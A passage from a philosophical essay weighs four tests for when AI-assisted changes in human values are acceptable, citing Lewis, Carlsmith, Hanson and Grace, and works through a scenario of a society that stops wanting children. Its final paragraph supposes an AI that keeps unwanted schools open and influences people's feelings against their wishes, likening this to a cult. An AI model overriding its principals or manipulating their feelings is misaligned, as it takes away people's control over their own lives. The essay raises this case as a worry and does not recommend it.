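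Ammann finds it harder to judge the case of someone who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system shows them a series of videos. Nobody forced them to watch, but they didn't set out to change, and the company behind the system may have mainly wanted to keep them watching. Obedient AI would probably produce many cases like this.

The main objection is that people can freely choose every step on the way to something terrible. A commenter on Ammann's post imagined a pill that pays you $1 million and makes you 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes you more willing to take the next. You could sign a contract that forbids your future self from taking more, but then your future self no longer directs the process.

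The test can also forbid good changes. Ammann accepts that it would rule out a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out. She presents her criteria as a starting point and wants to try them on parenting and education. These cases will be difficult, because a two-year-old has no settled view of what she wants to become and her parents can't avoid influencing her.

### What the change is for

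Under the terminal-values test, a change is acceptable if it serves things people value for their own sake and those things stay the same. Roger Dearnaley objected that human values don't divide neatly into ends and means.

People may also be bad at telling which of their own values are terminal. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* suggests that we tend to overstate how many are, and that something we once wanted as a means can become an end. A man who began saving because his family was poor may hate spending money long after he becomes rich. An AI that protected his terminal values might protect that aversion to spending as well.

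In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson said people don't know whether they want sex in order to have babies or babies in order to have sex. An AI that observes only their behaviour may not be able to tell either, because both motives can lead to the same behaviour. If so, the test gives no clear answer about many of the values that matter most.

### Power over later generations

All four tests concern people whose values change. But people can also influence the values of later generations, and the writer C. S. Lewis thought this could amount to tyranny.

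In *The Abolition of Man*, Lewis imagined one age that learns to control human nature. It would resist the influence of earlier ages and dominate all later ones. Later people might have wonderful machines, but they would be weaker than their ancestors, who had already decided how their descendants would use the machines. Lewis called the few people in control "the conditioners".

Parents have always influenced their children, but Lewis thought moral truth distinguished their influence from that of the conditioners. A father who believes in moral truth passes on what he received, like an old bird teaching a young one to fly. The conditioners believe in no such truth, so Lewis compared them to poultry-keepers, who shape young birds for purposes the birds don't know. On his view, a subjectivist who built AI to preserve today's values would be a tyrant even if those values were kind.

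Carlsmith replies that Lewis fails to distinguish between changing an existing person's values and helping to create a person with certain values. Breaking into a woman's house at night and altering her brain so that she loves joy instead of paperclips overrides what she wanted, whereas helping to create someone who loves joy overrides nobody, and he will probably be glad to exist. Carlsmith also denies that influencing someone necessarily makes him less free. Someone whose creators hoped he would choose joy can still think for as long as he likes and choose for his own reasons.

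These are good answers to the charge of slavery, but the conditioners could still make a mistake. Carlsmith takes that danger seriously, because people who treat values as raw material might destroy whatever was precious in them. If the conditioners also made later people content with the result, those people would have little reason to look for the mistake.

Hanson thinks we have no good reason to put our own values above our descendants'. He calls this preference partiality, like favouring one's own nation or preferred art form. In Quillette he compared it to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because settlers in space would eventually outnumber those who stayed. Nobody lives in space yet, so the two groups aren't rivals, and everyone on Earth could have descendants among the settlers.

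In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson describes developing AI as expanding into a larger space of possible minds. He suspects that evolution gave people a useful loyalty to certain groups, and that they wrongly extend it to every contrast between "us" and "them". He also sees no principled place to stop broadening what we care about, which could be a song, hip hop, or music in general. He asked Katja Grace why we shouldn't let our descendants choose what they become, as we choose for ourselves.

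Grace said that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value. Her more useful answer was that a world where nothing happened except a number in a ledger getting bigger would miss whatever she cares about, even though she isn't sure what that is. Hanson is right that the boundary between corrupted and changed values is unclear, but people can reject some futures without an exact boundary, just as they can tell that midnight is night without knowing the minute evening ended.

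Hanson's own attitude needs a defence too. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Partiality*, a recorded conversation, he told the philosopher Agnes Callard that he wasn't sure why he should care that future love and laughter take their present human form. Callard replied that he and his opponents had different brute preferences, and that neither side had given a reason. Hanson appealed to efficiency, meaning getting more of whatever people want. But people who want different things would use extra resources differently, so appealing to efficiency doesn't settle whose wants should shape the future.

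### A society that stops wanting children

Suppose AI designs a treatment that stops ageing, keeps people fertile and costs about as much as a bicycle. When it goes on sale, three-quarters of the adults under 40 in one country want to raise a child. They no longer need to hurry, so most put it off and ask their AI to help them plan the extra years. Fewer of their friends have babies, playgrounds become tennis courts, and children disappear from films. After ten years only one adult in 20 wants a child, and the others say they are happy and see parenthood as an unappealing hobby. The AI has obeyed every request, and nobody asked it to change what people care about.

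Part of the change makes sense, because a population that doesn't age needs fewer births. If people live for 80 years, a steady population of a million needs about 12,500 births a year. If they stop ageing and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in any year, it needs only 1,000. Even with no births, the population would take nearly 700 years to fall by half. But most people here no longer see any value in having children, which goes beyond wanting fewer of them.

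The four tests give different results:

| Test | Was the change acceptable? | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|
| People are glad afterwards | Yes, for nearly everyone | Carry out their new wishes, including closing schools |
| They would have approved beforehand, on reflection | Probably not for many of them, but it depends on how they reflect | Warn them before treatment, and give their earlier wishes weight later |
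| The process was legitimate | Partly | Point out what is influencing them, and help keep parenthood possible |
| The change serves fixed terminal values | It depends on why they wanted children | Find out why, and protect the wish if it was terminal |

A nurse who wanted two children at 30 wants none at 40, and she tells her AI to spend the money she has been saving for them on a boat. Under the afterwards test, the AI should simply buy the boat. Under the beforehand test, it should take account of what she would have thought at 30, but that might have depended on what she had done just before reflecting. She might have found the boat a sad exchange for children after a month of looking after her sister's baby, but an excellent one after a month of sailing.

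The legitimacy test gives a mixed result. The nurse chose the treatment and each delay herself, and she could still have a child at 140. But her AI may have shown her hundreds of stories about childless travellers because she enjoyed them. Her freedom to change her mind also depends partly on what everyone else has done, since she may find no midwife, no school and no other children for hers to play with.

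Under the terminal-values test, her reasons for wanting children matter most, though she may never have known what they were. If she wanted children so that somebody would look after her in old age, the treatment has removed that reason and she has lost nothing. If she wanted them for their own sake, the change is a loss even though she doesn't feel it.

If there are moral truths, this society could pass all four tests and still be wrong. Raising children might be one of the best things people can do, even though almost everyone there has stopped believing it. Or perhaps people used to overrate parenthood because evolution favoured those who did, and the new view is an improvement. An AI that only carries out wishes would do little to help them find out which is true.

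Lewis's worry takes an unusual form here, because the generation whose values changed doesn't die. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson argued that if change speeds up and lifespans hold steady or grow, generations with clashing values will overlap more. In this country the clash would be one-sided, with a few young people among millions of contented adults who never retire. Those adults overrode nobody's wishes, and the children they didn't have don't exist to be wronged, so Carlsmith's distinction still counts against calling them tyrants, but hardly anyone new will arrive to question their values.

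An obedient AI would follow the afterwards test by default, because the people giving it orders have already changed. It could also do most of what the legitimacy test requires. If the town council told it to close the last school, it could explain how hard the decision would be to reverse, suggest keeping one small building and two teachers, and then do as the council decided. It wouldn't need to know whether children are worth wanting, which makes legitimacy the most practical of the four standards.

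The beforehand test fits obedience less well. If the nurse had told her AI at 30 to keep the money for her children whatever she said later, it would have to disobey either her younger or her older self. The terminal-values test could require the AI to go further. If it decided that people had wanted children for their own sake, it might have to keep open schools that nobody wanted and influence people's feelings until they wanted babies again. That would look more like the cult's influence than a friend's enthusiasm for jazz.
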